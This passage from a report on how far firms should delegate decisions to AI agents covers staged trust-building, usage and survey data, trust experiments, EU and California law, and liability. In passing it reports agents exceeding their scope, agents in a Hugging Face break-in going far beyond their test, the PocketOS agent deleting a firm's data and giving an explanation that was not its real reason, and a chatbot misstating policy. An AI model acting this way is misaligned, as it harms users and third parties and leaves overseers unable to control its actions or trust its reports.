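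If a fault caused ten bad renewals a month, an audit of 10 percent of renewals would have only about a 4 percent chance of missing it for three months. The audit can find lasting faults, but perhaps only after 20 or 30 patients have received the wrong medicine. It would be safer to go from reviewing every renewal to reviewing half, then a quarter, while still reviewing every renewal of the most dangerous drugs.

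### Do limits ever come back down?

Critics of gradual delegation worry that limits are easier to raise than to lower. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, calls this "scope creep". In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she says that approving one use of AI in healthcare quickly leads to a much larger AI presence than anyone planned.

Utah's programme has grown fast. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion renews some psychiatric medicines, and the Utah Department of Commerce again set the opening phase at the first 250 requests, which suggests that the number is a convention rather than a calculation of risk. *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI may issue first prescriptions, including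 for acne. Doctronic's agreement forbids first prescriptions. Nolla's pilot has its own three stages, so the state is not simply relying on Doctronic's record for a new task, but it has started on harder decisions within a year of launching the first pilot.

An expiry date helps because the agent then keeps its authority only if someone decides to renew it. Utah's agreement has one, and the state can also end the pilot at any time. The retailer could let its agent's authority lapse every six months unless somebody signs off on the latest audit results.

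The retailer also needs enough trained staff to return to human approval of every claim if an alarm goes off. Reviewing every claim takes about 83 hours a week, while the mixed scheme described earlier takes about eight. If the retailer lays off the clerks it no longer needs, returning to full review would delay refunds, and a manager facing angry customers might ignore the alarm instead. Keeping some trained staff in other jobs, where they still decide a few claims each week, would make the demotion rule credible.

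Competition is another threat, since a firm that skips the stages gets the savings sooner. The pressure to skip them should be weak for small refunds. Nine weeks of trials cost the retailer about $31,000 more than trusting a good agent from the first day, which is less than five weeks of the savings the agent brings afterwards. The pressure is much stronger where good evidence takes years to collect or other people bear the losses. For example, a company that automates prescriptions too early saves money immediately, while patients bear much of the risk.

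A regulator can set a common pace, as Utah does, but regulators may also compete with each other. Doctronic has talked to officials in Arizona, and Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes. If one state requires 2,250 reviewed prescriptions and another requires 250, companies have a reason to prefer the second. States could reduce this problem by agreeing on a minimum test, or by making companies pay when their agents harm patients. Patients can still sue under Utah's waiver, although Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for errors.

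In "Starting Small and Renegotiation" (1999), the economist Joel Watson studied partners who don't know whether they can trust each other, so they begin with little at stake and let the stakes grow over time. An honest partner has a reason to cooperate because the relationship will be worth more later. If the stakes grow slowly enough, a dishonest partner does better by cheating early, which exposes them while the damage to the honest partner is still small.

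A refund agent doesn't gain from a false refund or suffer when the retailer lowers its limit. Shajari notes that agents, unlike employees, don't respond to the prospect of a better career or a ruined reputation. The retailer therefore can't assume that a larger role will make its agent more careful, or that a bad agent's faults will show up while the claims are small.

Starting small still makes statistical sense despite this objection, because the retailer can use 300 checked claims to estimate how often an agent errs on similar claims, whatever causes the errors. Those claims don't show how the agent will handle larger ones, so each increase in the limit needs new evidence from claims of the new size. The retailer can also give the agent's vendor incentives, for example with a contract that makes the vendor pay for wrong refunds above an agreed rate.

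Customers do have incentives of the kind Watson describes. A fraudster who knows that the agent's limit will soon rise from $563 to $2,000 can make a few honest claims now and wait to file a larger false one. The retailer should therefore raise the limit without announcing it, and have clerks check a larger share of claims for a few weeks afterwards.

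## Do firms and users extend trust as evidence comes in?

A retailer that has set pass marks for its refund agent gives it more freedom only when enough checked claims justify it. Without such rules, managers and users decide for themselves how far to trust an agent. Ideally their trust would be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the agent is for the task. But they may stop checking because they are used to the agent, or because their employer wants the savings.

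### How programmers' supervision changes with experience

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Its users can approve actions one by one or have them all approved automatically. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. The share rose gradually with experience and passed 40 percent by the 750th session.

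Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that experienced users are still supervising, but by letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt.

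That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Users who approve actions by hand can object by refusing a prompt, and users refuse about 7 percent of prompts. Once they switch to automatic approval, they can object only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if users were objecting less. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent in 32 percent of cases, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue on their own. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about three turns out of 100.

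The rise in automatic approval has a similar problem, because people who dislike an agent stop using it. If 200 of 1,000 new users approve everything automatically from the first day and the other 800 never do, and 100 of the 200 and 150 of the 800 reach their 750th session, the share using automatic approval doubles to 40 percent without anyone changing their mind. The mix of users seems to matter in Anthropic's data. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, while the number of users was doubling, and Anthropic suspects newcomers were part of the reason.

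Default settings and habit could also explain some of the rise. Approval by hand is the default, so some new users may keep to it only because they haven't found the alternative. A later Anthropic study puts average use at 20 hours a week, and anyone who answers prompts for that long has a good reason to turn them off, whether or not the agent has earned it. (Auto mode, in which a second model screens the actions, now offers a less drastic way to do this.)

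Still, experienced users have better evidence. By the rule of three, a programmer who has seen no serious mistake in 750 sessions can be 95 percent confident that such mistakes happen in fewer than one session in 250. After 50 sessions, the limit is only about one in 17. So it makes sense for people to approve more automatically with experience, provided they would have noticed a serious mistake. But new users already run a fifth of their sessions on automatic approval, which is harder to justify because they have almost no record to go on. To tell whether users are responding to evidence or acting out of habit, researchers would have to follow individual users and see whether they turn automatic approval off again after the agent makes a serious mistake.

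The agent's own behaviour also affects how much it does alone. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 percent of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation. An agent that asks about the hard parts gives its user some reason to trust it with the rest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

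In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, of which 0.8 percent were irreversible actions, about 80 percent of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to involve a person. The true share involving a person is probably lower, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not. A person was involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. If supervision followed the risk of error, the share would be higher on complex tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may assign more of the complex tasks.

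Anthropic's own staff are the closest example of users trusting an agent more as it improves. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a better agent needs less correcting, so interventions would fall even if staff watched it just as closely. Programmers can also check an agent's code by running it. As Anthropic points out, checking its work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust in those fields.

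### Why surveys of firms disagree

In surveys from 2026, the share of firms that let AI act without approval ranges from zero to 85 percent. For one of the larger surveys, EY, an accounting and consulting firm, worked with Oxford Economics to question 1,754 senior business and government leaders (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) announced the results on 3 December. In September, EY (2026) had published a smaller poll of 202 people in charge of AI at large American public companies.

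Other publishers surveyed different groups. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) draws on responses from 60 technology executives at American wholesale, retail and construction firms with at least $1 billion in revenue. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 managers by the research firm Vanson Bourne. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the August results of the news site VentureBeat's roughly monthly poll of its readers and panel members.

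| Survey | Who answered | What the firm allows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS, May | 60 executives | Fully autonomous action by agents | 0 percent |
| VentureBeat, August | About 118 people at organisations with autonomous agents | Some changes to live software without human review | 32 percent |
| EY and Oxford Economics, December | 1,754 leaders | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41 percent |
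| Vanson Bourne, November | 3,600 managers | AI acts within set rules without routine review, or completes whole processes without approval | 54 to 59 percent, depending on the kind of AI |
| EY, September | About 184 people at firms that use agents | Some systems work without real-time human involvement | 85 percent |

Much of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. A firm with one agent that reorders stationery by itself would count toward the 85 percent, but it would be unlikely to say that the agent makes material decisions. Vanson Bourne's question also covered chatbots, predictive software and process automation, some of which follows fixed rules and has run unattended for years.

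Small samples also make the results harder to interpret. PYMNTS found that 5 percent of retailers let agents act with human approval, but its percentages are consistent with about 20 firms per industry, so that would be a single retailer. Respondents may also not know the answer. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 26 percent of respondents to EY's September poll said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems.

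Survey questions about trust get lower figures than questions about what agents may do. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*, reports a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, in which 6 percent fully trusted agents with core business processes and 43 percent trusted them only with routine tasks. That survey is over a year older than EY's, but the two results would be compatible even without the gap, because a retailer can let an agent pay refunds under a spending cap without fully trusting it. Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports the more worrying result that 72 percent of 800 senior executives said they would approve an agent's critical decisions even if they couldn't see the reasons for them.

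Surveys about agents' mistakes vary just as widely. In EY's September poll, 36 percent reported an AI incident with material negative effects. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA, in which 65 percent had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. In the December survey, 99 percent reported at least one problem or near miss within a year that needed intervention. EY did not ask how serious these were, so a clerk who corrected one wrong refund would presumably count. The 99 percent figure therefore shows only that nearly everyone who uses agents has had to correct one.

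Most of the sponsors also have something to sell. EY advises firms on controlling AI, so it benefits if readers believe that problems are universal and good controls are rare. Workato and Amazon's cloud business, which sponsored the Harvard Business Review survey, sell tools for building agents. So does Dataiku, which commissioned the survey that Dayanand describes. A sponsor chooses the questions and the headline, though this doesn't make the answers false.

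In EY's survey, only 6 percent of organisations, or about 105 of 1,754, could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Since 41 percent let agents make or approve material decisions, at least 35 percent do so without all three capabilities. Only 65 percent of respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately.

The 6 percent with full coverage were more willing to delegate. Among them, 54 percent would let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33 percent of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46 and 24 percent. This is roughly what one would hope, because a firm that can see and reverse an agent's mistakes risks less by giving it authority. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77 percent of those with full coverage said they had stopped every such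 action before it took effect, compared with 62 percent of those without. The real gap might be larger, since a firm with poor monitoring may miss some mistakes. But better-run firms probably have both better controls and fewer accidents, and EconoTimes notes that the survey can't show that the controls caused the benefits.

### A sudden change of mind

VentureBeat's surveys seem to show that firms became more cautious within a month. In July 2026, 75 percent of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed some changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or were working to do so within a year. In August, that share fell to 56 percent, while the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

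Respondents had reasons for doubt. Among those whose organisations test agents before release, 61 percent said that, at least once in the previous 12 months, an agent or another AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. This doesn't mean that the tests usually fail, since a firm that releases 50 features a year would be in the 61 percent even if 49 of them worked.

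The fall from 75 to 56 percent may come partly from who answered. Each survey had a separate group of volunteers, and August's had only 140, including those without autonomous agents. In August, 53 percent of respondents made the final decision on buying AI, compared with 44 percent in July. Plumb points out that the figure also fell among these buyers, from 88 to 61 percent, but they too were different people each month. Use of OpenAI's testing tools jumped from 31 to 59 percent between the same two surveys. That jump probably also reflects different respondents, since over a quarter of these firms are unlikely to have adopted one company's product in a month.

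Earlier results also varied. In VentureBeat's June findings, reprinted by Machine Learning Times, about two-thirds of respondents allowed or were working towards unreviewed changes, although only one in 20 fully trusted automated tests. If the June figure has the same base, the share went from two-thirds to three-quarters to just over half in three months. The July break-in at Hugging Face may have frightened some firms, but VentureBeat didn't ask for reasons. If so, those firms were reacting to somebody else's agents rather than to the record of their own.

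One result from the July survey suggests that a bad experience doesn't always make firms delegate less. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that organisations whose agents had passed tests and then failed customers trusted the tests less, yet were moving faster towards autonomy. I think the more likely explanation is that ambitious firms run more agents, so they have both more failures and more plans for autonomy. It is also possible that firms respond to failures by removing the people who might catch the next one.

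### How much trust should a mistake cost?

Experiments can show more directly than surveys how people respond to an agent's record, because the researchers know exactly how reliable the system is. People lose confidence quickly after seeing a machine err, a well-known reaction that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in "Algorithm Aversion" (2015). In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

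An error should cost more trust than a success earns if the agent is usually right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use a standard formula for how far a perfectly rational person would move after each answer:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers the person has seen. n₀ is the strength of the person's first belief, expressed as a number of imagined earlier answers.

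If a manager believes that an agent is right 80 percent of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, a wrong answer should lower that estimate by 7.3 percentage points and a right one should raise it by 1.8. The error counts four times as much because it is more surprising, and for a manager who expects 98 percent accuracy, it should count 49 times as much. Algorithm aversion is therefore a mistake only when trust falls further than this, or when people give up a system that is still better than the alternative.

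Biswas and colleagues tested how closely people follow the formula. They recruited 240 American adults online to do three tasks with a simulated AI system: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The system was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

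Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under the formula. The manager in the example would lose 3.6 points of trust after an error instead of 7.3. The one-half figure is an average over successes and errors, so it doesn't show whether people gave errors extra weight, although it seems to contradict algorithm aversion. The two experiments also measured different things, since Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm and a human forecast, while Biswas and colleagues asked for an estimate after every answer, which may encourage people to keep count of successes and errors.

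When people learn this slowly, their first estimates affect their judgment for longer. Participants who were generally inclined to trust automation gave higher estimates before they had seen the AI do anything. Two managers might first estimate an agent's accuracy at 90 and 60 percent, each holding that estimate as firmly as if it were based on ten answers. After they watch the same ten answers, their estimates should be 15 points apart, but if they learn at half the proper rate, the gap will still be more than 22 points. Two branches of the same retailer could therefore set very different limits for the same agent, even with the same record.

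Participants decided whether to hand over a question mainly by how accurate they thought the AI was, and less by how confident they were in their own ability. The weak point is how people estimate that accuracy. The experiment made this unusually easy because participants learned the truth within seconds. Managers often don't, and even a manager who updates perfectly on the available evidence will trust an agent too much if nobody finds its mistakes.

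Overreacting to visible mistakes can be expensive too. Suppose the retailer's manager hears about a wrong $120 refund and has clerks review all 990 small claims again. The reviews would cost far more than they save, and the manager can learn little from one error when everyone expected the agent to make 20 a week.

There is also evidence that people like algorithms, at least until they see one fail. In "Algorithm Appreciation" (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. In "Overcoming Algorithm Aversion" (2018), a follow-up to their first paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to intervene may therefore make people comfortable with an agent whether or not their changes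 improve its work.

### Trust that carries over to other tasks

Biswas and colleagues gave participants the three tasks in random order, which made it possible to measure how much trust carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points more trust participants had at the end of one task, they began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Someone who finished the first task thinking the AI was right 80 percent of the time would therefore start the second about 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished at 40 percent.

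Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems a little harsh, because an assistant's performance on one task is some evidence of its general quality. But here that evidence was misleading, since the assistant answered nine in ten picture questions correctly and fewer than one in three grammar questions. Real agents can be just as uneven, so an agent's good record on refunds is weak grounds for letting it pay suppliers.

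People can also come to mistrust AI systems that have done nothing wrong. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and others on a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. They also cite Manoli and others, who found that people extended distrust from one harmful AI system to AI systems in general more than from one person who behaved the same way to people in general. A failed chatbot could therefore delay the adoption of a good invoice agent from another supplier. If managers consult it, a separate track record for each kind of decision protects the retailer from both undue distrust and undue trust.

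*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied trust in a task closer to office work, organising a series of university talks. The agent tracks which speakers have replied, proposes the next step and drafts the emails. The user can approve or edit each one, and the system turns the edits into written rules for next time. If a speaker asks to appear by video and no rule covers this, the agent stops to ask the user, then saves the answer.

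Ten people used the system in a laboratory over two days, with simulated speakers and each day of waiting for replies shortened to a minute or two. They became more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the agent more, but they still wanted control over unusual cases and actions that depended on the context. Three organisers also used the system for real events.

The participants' growing trust was partly justified, because the agent got better at following each user's wishes. They also saw its mistakes before any real speaker did, much as in shadow mode. But with ten participants and no comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of the agent's improvement on trust from the effect of two days of getting used to it. The participants' wish to keep control of the exceptions is consistent with how experienced Claude Code users let routine actions through and step in when something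 looks wrong.

### Evidence, familiarity or pressure?

Firms under pressure may hand decisions to agents before they have any record of how the agents perform. In EY's September poll, Neely reports, 47 percent of firms piloting or using agents said that someone had bypassed their AI governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. Executives have little reason to claim this falsely, so the true share may well be higher. But a single bypass was enough for a firm to be counted, and the poll doesn't show how much authority the agents received.

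Managers seem aware of the conflict between speed and control. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87 percent said that AI projects needed faster authorisation if their firm was to stay competitive, and 91 percent of those also wanted approval and control to work better. Strong governance and access controls were among the highest priorities for 45 percent, and deploying AI as quickly as possible was for 26 percent. But among companies that had deployed or expanded AI at speed, 25 percent reported losing track of what their AI was doing or what it had permission to do, so they don't have the track records they would need to judge their agents.

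Leaders also form expectations about agents before they have the evidence to support them. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) found that 61 percent of the leaders it surveyed expect most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them, though nobody can yet know whether those agents will deserve that autonomy. A manager who has promised the board autonomous agents will find it hard to report that one failed its trial.

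Yet evidence does seem to change decisions when firms collect it. EY found that 92 percent of organisations that formally reviewed their AI projects discovered problems, and Neely says these reviews changed deployment decisions. Caution can be just as detached from evidence. For example, the wholesale firms that PYMNTS surveyed all limited agents to looking things up, although they used AI more widely than firms in the other industries and were the most likely to have semi-autonomous AI as their five-year goal.

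Individual users appear to respond to both evidence and familiarity, and the available data can't separate the two. For firms, pressure and general expectations probably have more influence than evidence on when agents first get authority, while evidence matters more afterwards, often once something has gone wrong. This judgement about firms is based on surveys whose sponsors have a stake in the results, and better data on individual firms could overturn it.

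A retailer can check whether its trust in an agent follows the evidence. Before each quarter, the manager writes down the error rate they expect for each kind of decision, then compares it with the audit afterwards. If a clerk checks 30 refunds a week and catches 60 percent of the errors in them, a manager who expects an error rate of 0.5 percent should see about one error in three months. At the agent's actual rate of 2 percent, the clerk should find about five.

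## Which decisions must or should stay with a person?

The law limits how far a firm can leave some decisions to an agent, even one with an excellent track record. In Europe and California, people have rights when software decides about their job, loan or healthcare. These rules mostly require that a person can understand the decision and change it. Few require a person to approve each decision first.

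### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its longest list of duties for "high-risk" uses. These include software that helps a business decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, and software that judges whether a person is creditworthy, unless it is used to detect fraud. Handling refunds is not listed as high-risk, so these duties would not apply to the retailer's agent.

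The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override an output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not protect them, just as training did not seem to protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial.

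Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that firms using such a system have their own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to overrule the agent would probably not qualify.

These articles don't require a human in the loop. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a person on the loop may be enough. But when a system identifies people remotely, for example by face recognition, the Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

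None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The regulation also relaxed a duty to train staff. Firms must now take measures that support employees' learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that employees know enough about it.

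### When a score counts as a decision

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A wrongly refused $120 refund would probably not be significant enough to qualify.

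There are three exceptions: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, and when the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording that would allow the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

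Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers "solely" automated decisions, just by paying someone to click "approve". Human oversight should be meaningful, carried out by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who was refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the refusal,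 because the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency would say it hadn't decided anything.

This reasoning seems to apply to many arrangements that firms describe as having a human in the loop. If an agent ranks 300 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top ten, the agent has in effect rejected 290 people, even if the recruiter chooses whom to hire. But heavy reliance on an agent isn't always a sign of careless review, so a bank with a very accurate agent would want evidence that its clerks catch mistakes, such as how often they find errors planted as a test.

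People can contest a decision only if they know the reason for it. In February 2025, the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation they could understand of how the system had used their data, and that a mathematical formula was not enough.

### California's test for a human reviewer

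California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but firms have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision must tell people beforehand, let them opt out, and explain on request how it used the technology. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny lending, housing, education, work or healthcare.

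The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that no human is involved. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, quotes a three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who has that authority but never looks at the output would therefore fail the test.

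An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency dropped this wording to focus on the riskier uses and simplify compliance. The agency also removed insurance and essential goods from the list of significant decisions. The narrower rules give firms a reason to add a real reviewer, because firms that have one owe applicants no notice or opt-out. The rules also leave out cases where a machine strongly sways a person's decision, as in the hiring experiments described earlier.

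A firm doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who considers their evidence and can change the result. It can also refuse the opt-out for decisions about hiring, work assignments and pay, as long as the technology works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. That second exception doesn't cover dismissals, so a firm that lets software decide whom to fire must offer either an opt-out or an appeal.

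### Who pays when an agent is wrong?

When an agent harms someone, the firm using it is usually the first to face a claim. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

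In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded about C$812, including interest and fees.

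The ruling does not bind other courts, and it was based on the airline's lack of care, so a firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. But if the tribunal had accepted Air Canada's argument, the airline could have kept the sales its chatbot made without honouring the chatbot's promises. Moffatt would also have had nobody to sue, because a chatbot has no money and is not a legal person.

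The same reasons apply to an agent that acts. The firm chose the agent, set its limits and saves on wages, and it is the only party that can lower those limits when something goes wrong. If delegating a decision to an agent also removed the firm's liability, firms would gain most by delegating the decisions most likely to hurt people. A firm may recover its losses from the agent's supplier if the contract allows, but its customer can still claim from the firm.

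Employers can normally be sued over their hiring, and a lawsuit against the software company Workday may decide whether the supplier of their hiring software is liable too. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In 2024, the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In June 2026, the judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

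The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up this group and reject wider groups that could include millions of applicants. Workday says it is a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", and that each employer switches the features on and configures them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

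Workday, like SCHUFA, argues that somebody else made the decision. If American courts accept this argument, rejected applicants could still sue employers, but only one at a time, and they may never learn which employers used the software. Employers have a harder time blaming the software. Connecticut has barred them since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports.

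The law is less settled on harm that nobody intended and no customer agreed to, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but that experts doubt existing American law covers rogue agents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

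Neither is law. In the PocketOS case, the car rental firms that lost their bookings might count as third parties under such a rule, because they chose neither the programming agent nor its model. Developer liability would give such firms another party to sue. It wouldn't obviously excuse PocketOS, which let the agent run with a token that could delete everything.

Europe has a similar gap. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for a replacement. An updated directive on defective products treats software sold after 9 December 2026 as a product, but it only compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data. People wrongly refused a job or loan have to rely on discrimination and data protection law instead.

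### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risk to people. They reviewed product descriptions, surveys, case studies and research, listed 14 values that agents might help or harm, and considered how greater autonomy affects each one. They found that it increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. For efficiency and assistance, it increases both the benefits and the risks.

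"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" treats safety as the greatest concern. Actions that are harmless one by one can be dangerous in combination, and an agent with broad access can do whatever its user can do, such as deleting files or spending money, without setting off an alarm. People who trust the agent increase the risk by giving it more access. The paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the alarm ended only when people compared the different warning systems.

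Mitchell and colleagues use "fully autonomous" more narrowly than this report has so far, to mean a system that can write and run its own code beyond the constraints people have set. An agent that pays refunds without approval, but only with the tools and up to the limits the retailer chose, would be "semi-autonomous", which they think balances risk and benefit better. They want people to keep some control, but not necessarily to approve every action. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company where all four worked when they wrote the paper, is close to what they feared, because the agents went far beyond the test they were meant to be taking.

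The paper suggests that risk rises with autonomy, but it doesn't measure how much harm human control prevents. It also concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit, although it lists several benefits that grow with autonomy. The missile alarm is an unusually favourable case for human judgement, because the officers had independent warning systems to compare and a mistake could have killed millions. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of a claim has nothing to check it against.

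Accountability is another reason to keep people in decisions about jobs, credit and care, even where the agent stays within its limits. A loan officer who turns somebody down can be asked why and disciplined for a bad reason. An agent can produce an explanation, but as the PocketOS "confession" showed, it may not be the real reason the agent acted, and nothing happens to the agent if the reason was bad.

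Another reason to keep a person involved is the right to contest a decision. Rules and training data cover the usual cases, but a person can also consider information that doesn't fit on the form. For example, a nurse may learn that a patient stopped taking a medicine because it made her dizzy at work, and see that the repeat prescription should not go ahead.

The people who bear the risk also haven't agreed to it. When an employer lets an agent screen applicants, the employer saves money, but the applicants risk being wrongly rejected and can't choose a different screening method. A retailer that lets an agent pay refunds, by contrast, mostly risks its own money. Creel and Hellman's "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022) argues that if most employers use the same software, one flaw could shut a candidate out of a whole trade, whereas a candidate rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can apply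 elsewhere. The argument is weaker if employers' systems differ. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but the company says that each one sets it up differently.

Some people would object even to a perfectly accurate agent, because they think someone about to lose a job deserves to hear it from a person who has thought about them. This objection is a clearer reason to have a person hold the conversation than to have a person make the decision.

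### The case against mandatory approval

If an agent makes fewer mistakes than people, requiring people to decide means accepting more mistakes, each of which harms someone. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 messages a year from patients who need urgent help. If nurses overlook 3 percent and an agent overlooks 2 percent, leaving the sorting to nurses delays help for 100 more patients a year. Those patients didn't agree to that risk either, and nobody will tell them that the agent would have noticed their messages.

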